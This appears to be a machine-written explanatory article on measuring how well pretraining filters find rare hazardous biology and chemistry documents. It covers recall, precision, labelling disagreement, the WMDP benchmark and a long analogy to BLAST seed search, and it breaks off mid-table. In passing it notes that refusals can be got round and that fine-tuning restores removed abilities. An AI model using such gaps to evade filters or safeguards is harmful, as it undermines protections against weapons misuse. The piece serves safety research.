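# How reliably rare hazardous knowledge can be located in trillion-token pretraining corpora

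## The corpus, the target and the measures of a search

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers collect an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and train the model to predict each next piece of it from the pieces before. Nearly all of that text is harmless, but a tiny part could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and some developers now try to find and delete that part before training begins. Their success depends on how many dangerous documents the search misses, which is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of them.

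A corpus is a collection of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers or encyclopedia articles. Software splits each document into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Developers give the size of a corpus in tokens, but the filters they use to exclude material mostly assess whole documents. Corpora have grown very fast. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), a paper on searching such collections, lists the Brown Corpus of 1967 at one million tokens, Gigaword of 2011 at four billion and FineWeb-Edu of 2024 at 1.4 trillion.

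In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a corpus of English web text and trained models on what remained. The corpus had about 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents, or roughly 1,220 tokens per document. At that average length, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would hold about 8.2 billion documents. A person working around the clock and spending ten seconds on each document would need about 2,600 years to check them all.

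Suppose that one document in a million is hazardous, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured. The corpus then contains about 8,200 hazardous documents. The real share, called the prevalence, depends on the subject and on what a developer counts as hazardous. The total number of documents is also uncertain, because length varies with the kind of text. In the smaller mixture that O'Brien and colleagues used for a final stage of training, the documents in a set of instructions and answers averaged under 300 tokens. Ten trillion tokens of that text would make about 34 billion documents.

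A document may also be hazardous only in part. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from snatches of it in a few of its English training documents. If short passages can teach that much, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep a hazardous passage or discard the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, their models lost less of their ability in biology than models trained on document-filtered text. Most published filters still work on whole documents, so the counts below are of documents.

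### Why remove text before training

A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a body of knowledge. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also add a classifier, a second model that scores prompts and answers for danger.

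The knowledge tends to stay in the model. Users find wordings that get round a refusal, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose files are public) can switch off the outside checks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises that literature as showing that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen text, can restore a suppressed ability at negligible cost.

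Filtering the pretraining data withstands later fine-tuning better than safeguards added after training do. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions, then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens about the subject they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still performed worse on that subject than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning. Those safeguards failed more than ten times sooner.

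Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter costs under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is harder to get than the computing. The research dataset and test questions they used, which cover a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack the data. It does little when someone pastes the missing information into the prompt, because the filtered models could use a supplied passage nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

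Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a bad pretraining filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the whole model again. It is therefore worth knowing beforehand how much a filter misses, but developers have said little about this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as the obstacles at scale. Filtering practice is also uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual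 harms" to future training runs.

### Counting hits and misses

A search can flag a hazardous document (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also flag a harmless document (a false positive) or correctly leave it unflagged (a true negative). Accuracy is useless as a score here because hazardous documents are so rare that a search that flagged nothing would still be correct on 99.9999% of the example corpus.

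Two other measures do the work. Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the search flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. People who want a single number often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both ingredients are. It can also hide exactly the thing a safety team wants to know. Here are two invented searches of the same corpus, with its 8,200 hazardous documents:

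| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents flagged (true positives) | 7,790 | 4,510 |
| Hazardous documents missed (false negatives) | 410 | 3,690 |
| Harmless documents flagged (false positives) | 7,380 | 820 |
| Recall | 95% | 55% |
| Precision | 51% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The F1 scores are identical, but search B leaves nine times as many hazardous documents in the training data. In counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. False positives and false negatives both lower the score, so a search can make up for its misses by raising fewer false alarms. Search B misses 3,280 more hazardous documents than search A but wrongly flags 6,560 fewer harmless ones, and the two differences cancel out. In this example, keeping one page on weapons lowers F1 only as much as wrongly deleting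 two pages on cell biology. Few developers would weigh the two errors this way. Search A deletes 7,380 harmless documents out of 8.2 billion, which is less than one in a million.

Results from real models mostly agree with this. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the same study by EleutherAI, which led it, reports that deleting roughly a tenth of the training data did little harm on most general tests. The researchers came to think that filtering too little is the more common worry. However, the losses are uneven. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested filters on models at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, the main loss from an overly aggressive filter was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

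A search's position between A and B depends largely on its threshold. Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds with the same classifier. Their filter removed 2.02% of the documents in the final training mixture at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96% at 0.0105. Rathi and Radford set their thresholds where F1 was highest to compare methods fairly, then tested lower ones. Trading precision for recall made even poor classifiers effective filters, provided the model was trained with enough data and computing power.

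All these measures require labelled documents, which come from a test set, never from the corpus itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist, a list of terms whose presence flags a document, on two such sets. The blocklist found its target about equally well in both, with a recall of 98.02% on the first and 98.21% on the second. Its F1 score fell from 73% to 61% because the second set contained extra web pages, many of them harmless ones that the blocklist flagged.

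The slight rise in recall, from 98.02% to 98.21%, may also be misleading. The extra web pages were in the test set because the blocklist had already flagged them, so it was almost certain to find them. Counting all 1,027 of the added hazardous pages as found is enough to account for the rise. The higher figure therefore adds almost nothing to what the lower one showed about the pages the blocklist does not flag.

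Precision measured on a test set carries over to the corpus even less well. Over a third of the documents in that second set were on the target subject, compared with one in a million in the example, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged documents when the target is rarer.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some. A classifier built on a large model scored an F1 of 0.96 on these documents, and a much smaller classifier scored 0.94. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone reduced dangerous knowledge, but adding the larger one as a second step removed that benefit. The model trained on the two-step filter's output did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences between real training documents and the synthetic ones in the test.

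### Filtering and tracing

Filtering is a search done before training, so it has to judge every document without evidence from a finished model about which ones matter. Tracing starts after training, with something the model has produced, such as a dangerous answer, and an investigator looks for the training documents responsible for it.

The simplest way to trace a model's output to its training data is to search the corpus for the same words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of Internet text that can count occurrences of a short string in under half a second. But a matching passage need not be the one the model learned from. Training data attribution is meant to identify the documents that influenced the output. Influence functions, the best-known example, estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had been given slightly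 more or less weight in training.

Recall applies to both kinds of search, but the targets differ. A filter should catch every document with hazardous content, while a trace should catch the documents that influenced the model. These sets may not match, because a model may learn nothing from a dangerous page that appears once in its training data, and may piece together hazardous knowledge from pages that look harmless. Tracing comes too late to keep the knowledge out of the current model, but it can show the developer what the filter missed, so that the next filter is better. Chen and colleagues suggest also using influence functions to choose what to filter, which would make the distinction between filtering and tracing less clear.

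### A comparison from biology

Biologists have a similar search problem and have worked on it for far longer, though this is an analogy and their results don't automatically carry over to text filtering. In sequence search, a researcher compares a query, the string of letters representing a gene or protein, with a large database to find sequences that share a common ancestor with it. The thorough method compares every letter of the query with every letter of the database. According to Kucherov (2018), in *Evolution of biosequence search algorithms*, databases had outgrown that method by the end of the 1980s. Programs such as BLAST took over. They first look for short matches, called seeds, and make the full comparison only around those, so they discard most of the database without comparing it in full. *Dependencies and Dataflow in Seed-Filter-Extend Pipelines* (2026) describes this approach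 as still widespread.

A biologist's search for related sequences is similar enough to hazard filtering to be a useful comparison. Both look for a few items in a vast collection, and both save computation with a fast first pass that can permanently discard a true match. Either can miss a related item that has changed too much to be recognized, or return an unrelated one that matches by chance. Biologists have measured these errors for decades, and they call recall "sensitivity".

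No published work on filtering text for hazards appears to draw the analogy, although tools have passed between the fields in both directions. The index that Xu and colleagues built uses a data structure common in genetics, and they mention cleaning up training data as a possible use. *The Anatomy of a Search and Mining System for Digital Archives* (2016) describes a tool for historians that uses a version of BLAST, with three-letter strings as seeds, to compare documents. In the other direction, biologists adopted MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two long texts overlap, which Kucherov notes was already in use on web pages.

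The analogy is weakest on what makes two things related. Biological relatives share an ancestor and diverge through mutations that follow known statistics, but two documents can teach the same procedure even if neither author has read the other and the texts have hardly a phrase in common.

Maiwald and colleagues used a sequence search to filter viral proteins out of the training data for a protein language model, which trains on protein sequences instead of prose. They first found 434,907 sequences labeled as viral in the database. They then searched for every sequence at least 30% identical to one of those over most of its length, which raised the total to 2,363,337. Filtering by label alone would have left more than 1.9 million of these sequences in the training data.

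## What makes a document hazardous

A search has a recall only for a particular target, and a developer who wants to filter out weapons knowledge could be aiming at several different things. The target might be text on a dangerous topic, text that states dangerous knowledge, or text that makes the trained model better at a dangerous task. These overlap a good deal, but each includes documents that the others leave out. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer wants a model that can't repair mechanical watches:

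| Document | About watches? | States how to repair one? | Makes the model better at repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watchmaker's obituary | Yes | No | No |
| The hundredth copy of a repair manual | Yes | Yes | No |
| A family memoir with one page on a repair trick described nowhere else | No | Yes | Yes |
| A course on small gears and springs that never mentions watches | No | No | Yes |

A filter that removes every document about watches catches the obituary and the manual. Its recall on these four documents is 100% for those on the topic, 50% for those that state the knowledge, and zero for those that improve the ability.

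Developers ultimately care about a model's abilities, and Rathi and Radford define filtering as removing data that improves an unwanted capability. In practice, they labelled text as medical or not medical, which is closer to labelling by topic. It is hard to avoid substituting topic for ability, because directly measuring what one document adds to a model's ability would require training the model twice, once with the document and once without it.

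In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) looked for computer security text that stated knowledge rather than merely discussing hacking. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for usable procedural detail and kept only those that scored 9 or more.

### Dual-use science

Much of the science that could help a weapons maker also helps doctors and vaccine developers. US government policy calls the most worrying part of it "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield something that could be misused, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. Applying the definition requires a forecast, and experts make very different ones. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, showed the definition to experienced reviewers and asked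 how much of today's synthetic biology could fall under it. The reviewers' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged about 46%.

Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 synthetic biology papers. The expert who answered 3% would expect 30 of the 1,000 to be hazardous, and the filter may have found them all. If the expert who answered 100% is right, every paper is hazardous and the filter has missed 900.

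Li and colleagues handled dual use by sorting knowledge into three levels: general science, which a model should keep; expert-level material; and weapons knowledge, which a model should not have. They targeted the middle level, hoping that removing it would also remove the weapons knowledge. But the middle level is hard to separate from ordinary science. When they used unlearning to erase it from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score on college biology fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score on a general virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

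Li and colleagues think some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use and is fairly safe to remove. They are more cautious about computer security, where defenders need most of what attackers know. They did not try unlearning on chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

### A hazardous page in a harmless book

If a long handbook has one hazardous page, a labeller has to decide whether the whole handbook counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, which in effect treated all of it as hazardous.

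Counting by document also gives that handbook the same weight as a manual that is hazardous throughout. If nine documents contain 100 hazardous tokens each and a tenth contains 10,000, a search that finds only the first nine has a recall of 90% by document but finds only 8% of the hazardous tokens. Labelling individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, avoids this problem.

### Facts that are harmless apart

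Some knowledge isn't in any single document. Suppose one web page gives the latitude of a buried chest and another gives its longitude. Someone with only one of the pages would have to search a line thousands of kilometres long, but a model trained on both could give the chest's location.

A filter that assesses each document separately can't handle this case well. If it keeps both pages, the model can infer the location. But nothing on either page marks it as hazardous, so a filter strict enough to remove one would also remove a great many pages that belong to no dangerous combination. Keeping both wouldn't lower the filter's measured recall, which could still be 100%, because labellers who read the pages separately would mark both as harmless.

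Checking every combination of documents is infeasible. The example corpus of 8.2 billion documents contains about 34 quintillion pairs (3.4 × 10¹⁹), and some combinations would need three or more documents.

Defining the target by ability doesn't solve the problem, because what a document adds depends on the rest of the corpus. Let v(S) be the model's skill at the task after training on corpus S. One natural measure of what document d contributes is then:

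contribution of d = v(S) − v(S without d)

Suppose v is 1 if the model can find the chest and 0 if it can't. The latitude page contributes 1 if the corpus also contains the longitude page, and 0 otherwise. If the corpus contains two copies of each page, removing any one copy changes nothing, so all four documents contribute 0 even though the model can still find the chest.

Li and colleagues partly dealt with this by treating the components of a weapon as hazardous in themselves. For computer attacks, they chose components with mainly offensive uses. The approach works if at least one necessary component has few innocent uses, but not if every component is ordinary science. They also note that a model may know all the components and still be unable to work out how to combine them, though this is less reassuring as models get better at reasoning.

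### Where the labels come from

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filters with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, as did Chen and colleagues. The version that Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,520 of them on biology. Academics and technical consultants first worked out the steps an attacker would have to take, then wrote questions about the knowledge needed at each step. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

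The questions cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, components of it and topics close to it, but not that knowledge itself, because publishing it would help attackers. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information.

People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI thought some of the remaining biology questions were too harmless, and the team removed some for "insufficient dual-use potential", according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. It also cut some overlong security questions. The conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 questions.

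Some evidence supports using the public questions as a proxy for what a model knows. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, and unlearning lowered both scores by similar amounts. This is weaker evidence that the public questions can identify hazardous documents, because a filter could remove the text that teaches the public answers and leave text that teaches the withheld ones.

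For documents, researchers use two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget set contains material a model should not learn, including the papers behind the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in this set and 66,360 in the biology retain set, a sample of general biology that the model should learn. The retain set excludes papers in the forget set and any that matched certain keywords.

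O'Brien and colleagues call these "Gold" labels. They are probably the best available, but they are rougher than the name suggests. There are 16 forget papers for every biology question in the first version of WMDP, so experts probably did not check each paper for hazards. The keyword rule also removes from the retain set many harmless papers that use the vocabulary of dangerous subjects, the kind a filter is most likely to flag by mistake.

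The harmless label may also be unreliable. Li and colleagues collected biology papers for the retain set, which preserves a model's general knowledge during unlearning, but then used Wikipedia text instead. Unlearning worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget set. They attributed this to the risk of the model relearning what it had lost. If they are right, some of the "harmless" papers help with the dangerous questions.

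Nearly all the labelled documents are scientific papers, while a pretraining corpus also contains lectures, news and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a small language model rewrite each paper in the forget set as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in their larger test set, 2,444 are original papers and 7,338 are rewrites. Each rewrite has the same label as its source, even if the small model left out the hazardous details.

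The other 1,027 are web pages that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled as on target. O'Brien and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it did well on documents that already had labels. Using a model made it practical to cover about 75,000 real web pages, which no panel of experts could easily do. However, Llama 3.3 70B had also picked the terms for the blocklist that these labels helped to test. If the model doesn't recognise a kind of hazard, both the filter and its test are likely to miss that hazard.

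Chen and colleagues made their synthetic documents by having one model answer WMDP questions and another answer ordinary science questions. The labels are nearly certain because the researchers chose the questions, but the text is unlike most of the web, which may be why the test scores were misleading. The researchers also read samples of the real text that their filter had flagged, and found that it matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. This checked the filter's precision but couldn't show what it had missed.

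### How far labellers agree

Greene and colleagues also asked 18 experts to rate the risk of four real student projects in synthetic biology on a five-point scale. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project, and the ratings for some projects covered four of the five points. The projects were hard cases, chosen because they raised some concern, and the experts worked alone, whereas official reviewers discuss projects in groups. Still, a filter's recall is also most in doubt on documents that are hard cases.

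Raw agreement can be misleading. If two labellers each mark 90% of documents as harmless at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two labellers in the example agreed 91% of the time, kappa would be only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two labellers.

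*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cyber risk, had three annotators grade the same material. Pairs of annotators chose the same grade 52.5% of the time and came within one grade 86.8% of the time, for an alpha of 0.615. Other projects report closer agreement. In *ConceptGuard* (2026), two graduate students checked whether concepts were dual-use and reached a kappa of 0.81. In *BioDisclose* (2026), annotators graded how much usable detail a model's answer gave away and reached 0.932.

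These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the materials and scales differ. But the pattern makes sense, because people can agree more easily on how much detail a text contains than on how much harm it might cause. That is a reason to prefer stated knowledge as a target, even though ability matters more.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used a panel of five models to separate requests for harmful code from requests for security knowledge, and did not check the results against human labels.

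Label errors limit how accurately recall can be measured. *BioDisclose* also introduces an automated judge and compares it with human labels. In separating background from seriously detailed disclosure, the judge had a precision of 0.854 and a recall of 0.911. Most of the important errors were close to that boundary, on answers full of technical language that gave little real help.

Suppose researchers tested a filter against labels this accurate. If the human labels are correct, about 15% of the items labelled hazardous would be harmless. A perfect filter would not flag those items, so its measured recall would be only 85%. A filter that copied the judge exactly would score 100% while missing 9% of the hazardous items. A difference of a few points in recall between two good filters may therefore show only which one shares more of the judge's mistakes.

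### Grading data by risk

Some biosecurity researchers want to label dangerous data at its source, before AI developers can collect it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data, with tighter controls at each level:

| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open, with optional monitoring |
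| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

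Under the proposal, most biological data would be at level 0. At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure facility and would not take the data away. The proposal followed a 2025 conference after which more than 100 researchers called for safeguards against misuse of AI in biology (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, 2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) has a similar system of tiers for AI tools.

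The best argument for controlling data is that models seem to need it. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks about viruses. When researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on data of the kind left out, its predictions about human viruses improved. Excluding data therefore does little good if anyone can download it and fine-tune the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues, like O'Brien and colleagues, expect data to be harder to get than computing power, and they add that controlling data could make it safer to release models openly.

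Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels depend on the assumption that models mainly learn abilities close to the content of their training data. Some models already predict how well viruses will fare from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the higher levels are meant to protect. If models can generalise that far, the levels will need revision.

Restrictions also slow legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the US can take months to reach decisions, some of which scientists have found arbitrary. They want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and public money for the secure facilities. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is sympathetic to the proposal but raises the problem of the first days of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift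 the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but how much that helps depends on how quickly someone decides that the outbreak is significant.

A broader objection is about who decides what to remove. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to filter out hazards can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who alters a public dataset can even change the models of developers who train on it without knowing it was altered.

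Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for personal judgment. They criticise US research policy for making scientists decide what is "reasonably anticipated", but their own levels use the same phrase. They would have an independent board turn the levels into lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Reviewers would probably agree more often working from such lists, but lists leave things out. None of the four projects that divided Greene and colleagues' experts needed a formal review under US policy, because none involved a listed agent, toxin or experimental outcome.

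## Cheap first passes and the documents they never examine

Some text filters also start from a list and have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that first searches every document for a fixed set of terms, which takes very little computing. Only documents with at least two of the terms go on to a classifier, which is slower but assesses the text as a whole. The rest stay in the training data without going through the classifier.

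Biologists have searched sequence databases in much the same way since the 1980s. They can also run a slower method on the same data and count what the quick first pass missed, so they know far more than text researchers do about what such a pass loses.

### How BLAST works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. Related proteins often differ in many letters, so a search program has to score partial matches. It lines up a stretch of one protein with an equally long stretch of the other and scores each pair of letters. Identical letters and letters that often replace each other in evolution raise the score, while unlikely replacements lower it. The program then looks for the pair of stretches with the highest total. Finding that pair exactly takes time proportional to the product of the two proteins' lengths, so the exact method became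 too slow as databases grew.

Altschul, Gish and colleagues (1990), in *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool*, introduced a shortcut. They reasoned that a high-scoring stretch will probably contain at least one very short piece that matches very well. For proteins, their program BLAST works in three steps:

1. It takes every run of four letters in the query, called a word, and lists all the four-letter words that would score at least some threshold, T, against it. The list therefore includes near matches as well as the query's own words. It typically has about 50 words for each letter of the query, or 12,500 for a query of 250 letters.
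2. It scans the database for words on the list. Each one it finds is a hit, or seed.
3. It extends each hit in both directions and keeps a running score, stopping when the score has dropped a set distance below its best value. If the best value is high enough, BLAST reports the match.

The DNA version is simpler. DNA has only four letters, and the program looks for exact copies of longer words from the query, often 12 letters long.

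Stopping an extension early rarely misses a better match. Altschul and colleagues put the chance at about one in a thousand. The larger loss comes from the scan. If a related protein contains no word on the list, BLAST never extends anything in it, however high the full score would have been. The protein doesn't appear in the results, and the user can't tell it from the thousands of unrelated proteins that don't appear either.

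The threshold T controls this loss. Lowering T puts more words on the list, which produces more hits and takes more time. In 1990, a search took about nine seconds if it had about a 10% probability of missing a match that scored 70, a score well above what chance would produce. Cutting that probability to 2% doubled the time. Altschul and colleagues chose a T of 17, which they expected to miss about a tenth of the matches scoring near 70 and a fifth of those scoring 55, about the lowest score that stands out from chance.

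Those predictions came from random sequences, and the results were quite different when Altschul and colleagues compared BLAST with the full calculation on real protein families. Using a woolly monkey protein to search the globins, the family that includes haemoglobin, the full calculation found 178 with moderate scores, between 50 and 80. BLAST was predicted to miss about 24 of them, but it missed 43. In the globins, the letters that stay the same are spread fairly evenly along the chain, so distant relatives share few short pieces that match well. In a family of immune proteins, BLAST was predicted to miss 8 of 33 moderate matches but missed only 2.

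With the same settings, BLAST's recall was therefore 76% for one group of moderate matches and 94% for the other. BLAST did better still on strong matches, finding 88 of the 89 globins that scored over 80. A test made up mainly of strong matches would have made BLAST look nearly perfect.

By 1997, extending hits took over 90% of BLAST's running time, and most extensions produced no useful match. In *Gapped BLAST and PSI-BLAST*, Altschul, Madden and colleagues (1997) introduced a two-hit rule, under which BLAST extended a hit only if it found another within 40 letters, with the same spacing between the two in both proteins. Requiring two hits would have lost many matches, so they lowered T from 13 to 11 (words were now three letters long). With both changes, BLAST found about 3.2 times as many hits but made only about 0.14 times as many extensions. When comparing a bean protein with a horse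 globin, it made 2 extensions instead of 15.

In simulations, the two-hit rule also missed fewer of the matches scoring above a moderate level than the old rule did. So a stricter first pass can have better recall than a looser one if its designers relax something else and can measure the result.

### Eleven matches in a row

A standard example from DNA search shows how easily a seed can miss a real match. Suppose two related sequences share a region of 64 letters, and each letter independently has a 70% chance of matching. The usual DNA version of BLAST examines the region further only if it finds 11 matches in a row.

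The chance that any particular 11 letters all match is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. A run of 11 can start at 54 places in the region, so the expected number of runs, counting overlapping ones separately, is 54 × 0.0198 = 1.07. BLAST finds only 30% of such regions, even though they average more than one run each.

To calculate that figure, let N(n) be the chance that the first n letters contain no run of 11 matches. N(n) is 1 when n is less than 11, because a run won't fit, and N(11) = 1 − 0.7¹¹. After that:

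N(n) = N(n − 1) − 0.3 × 0.7¹¹ × N(n − 12)

The amount subtracted is the chance that the first run ends at letter n. For that to happen, the last 11 letters must match, the letter before them must not, and the first n − 12 letters must contain no run. Repeating the step up to 64 letters gives N(64) = 0.70, so the chance of at least one run is 0.30. *PatternHunter* (Ma, Tromp and Li, 2002) gives the same figure.

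The average is misleading because the runs come in clusters. Once 11 consecutive letters match, just one more match creates another run starting one place later. Brown, Li and Ma (2004), in *Homology Search Methods*, calculate that regions with at least one run have 3.56 on average. The extra runs don't help BLAST, since one is enough to start an extension, and 70% of regions have none. If the 54 starting places were independent, BLAST would find 66% of the regions rather than 30%.

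Doubling the region to 128 letters at the same 70% identity also raises the chance of a run, from 30% to a little over half, because a longer region has more places where one can occur.

### What better seeds gained

Ma and colleagues reduced the clustering with a program called PatternHunter, which still requires 11 matching letters but doesn't require them to be next to each other. A string of ones and zeros marks which positions must match. For example, the pattern 1110111 requires six matches and ignores the letter in the middle.

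The 11-match pattern covers 18 letters, so it fits into the 64-letter region in only 47 places and produces slightly fewer hits on average than a pattern of 11 consecutive letters, 0.93 against 1.07. Yet its chance of at least one hit is 0.47. When the pattern shifts by one place, most of the positions it checks fall on letters it ignored before, so another hit needs several new matches. Hits are therefore less likely to cluster in the same region and more likely to occur in different ones.

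The improvement requires almost no extra computation, because a pattern with 11 required letters produces no more accidental hits than a run of 11. Users can also choose a faster search instead of a more sensitive one. Brown and colleagues note that a spaced pattern with 12 required letters is about as sensitive as BLAST's run of 11 but produces only a quarter as many hits.

A single spaced seed still misses more than half of these regions. Later programs therefore used several patterns at once and examined a region if any of them hit. According to *Multiple spaced seeds for homology search*, PatternHunter II came close to the sensitivity of exact alignment while running at the speed of BLAST's DNA search. Choosing the best set of patterns is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. The program's 16 patterns took 12 days to compute, though the same paper describes a simpler method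 that found a better set in 17 seconds.

Spacing can't do much for weak matches. The chance of at least one hit is never higher than the expected number of hits. If only half the letters in the 64-letter region match, the expected number of hits for a run of 11 is 54 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.026. A spaced pattern fits in fewer places, so its expected number is lower. No single arrangement of 11 required letters can therefore find more than about 2.6% of such regions. Finding more takes additional or shorter seeds, and both produce more accidental hits to check.

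The best pattern also depends on what the matches look like. *Good spaced seeds for homology search* reports that the ranking of patterns changes with how similar the sequences are. Brown and colleagues took the best pattern of a certain size for non-coding DNA and tested it on DNA that codes for proteins. It hit only 58.5% of the true matches, ranking 11,258th out of 24,310 possible patterns. The three best patterns for coding DNA hit between 84.3% and 85.5%. Coding DNA is read in groups of three letters, and all three patterns ignored the last letter of each group, which changes more freely than the others.

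For this reason, biologists define a seed's sensitivity relative to a model of the matches they hope to find. *Probabilistic Arithmetic Automata and their Applications* (2010) defines it as the probability that the seed hits a random alignment of a given length drawn from that model. The figure of 0.47 applies to one pattern on 64-letter regions with 70% identity, and it is little guide to how the pattern will perform on other kinds of regions.

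### The blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has much the same structure as BLAST, with blocklist terms as seeds and a classifier in place of the extension step. To make the list, they used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 papers from the forget set for scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text. They then used the model to check whether each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, they kept a term only if papers on the target subject made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms.

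Common words caused a similar problem in BLAST. Its DNA program drops words that occur much more often in the database than chance would predict, because they would fill the results with matches of little interest. This reduces false alarms, but it can also lose a true match that has no other seed.

A document goes to the classifier only if it contains at least two terms from the blocklist. This resembles BLAST's two-hit rule, except that the terms can be anywhere in the document. In the pretraining corpus, 34.5 million documents met this threshold. The blocklist was the only check on the other 91.58%, about 375 million documents.

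For the main pretraining run, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist caught. For one version of the smaller final training mixture, they used the classifier, which cleared a little under half of the escalated documents. They also trained a model on data filtered with a much less strict classifier at both stages. That classifier cleared about 89% of the escalated pretraining documents, so the filter removed only 0.94% of the corpus.

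O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted everything, writing that they "erred on the side of over-filtering" to keep false negatives low. This guards against the classifier wrongly clearing a hazardous document, but not against the blocklist missing one.

### What the 98% measures

On O'Brien and colleagues' two test sets, the blocklist's precision was 58.28% and 44.02%, and its recall, as given earlier, was 98.02% and 98.21%. The researchers call this "near-perfect recall" and conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of documents on the target subject.

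The second recall adds nothing to the first, because the blocklist had already flagged every added web page. The published percentages and document counts make it possible to separate the added pages from the rest:

| | Papers and rewrites | Added web pages |
|---|---|---|
| On the target subject | 9,782 | 1,027 |
| Of these, flagged by the blocklist | about 9,588 | 1,027 |
| Off the target subject | 12,884 | 6,637 |
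| Of these, flagged by the blocklist | about 6,864 | 6,637 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 100% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 13.4% |

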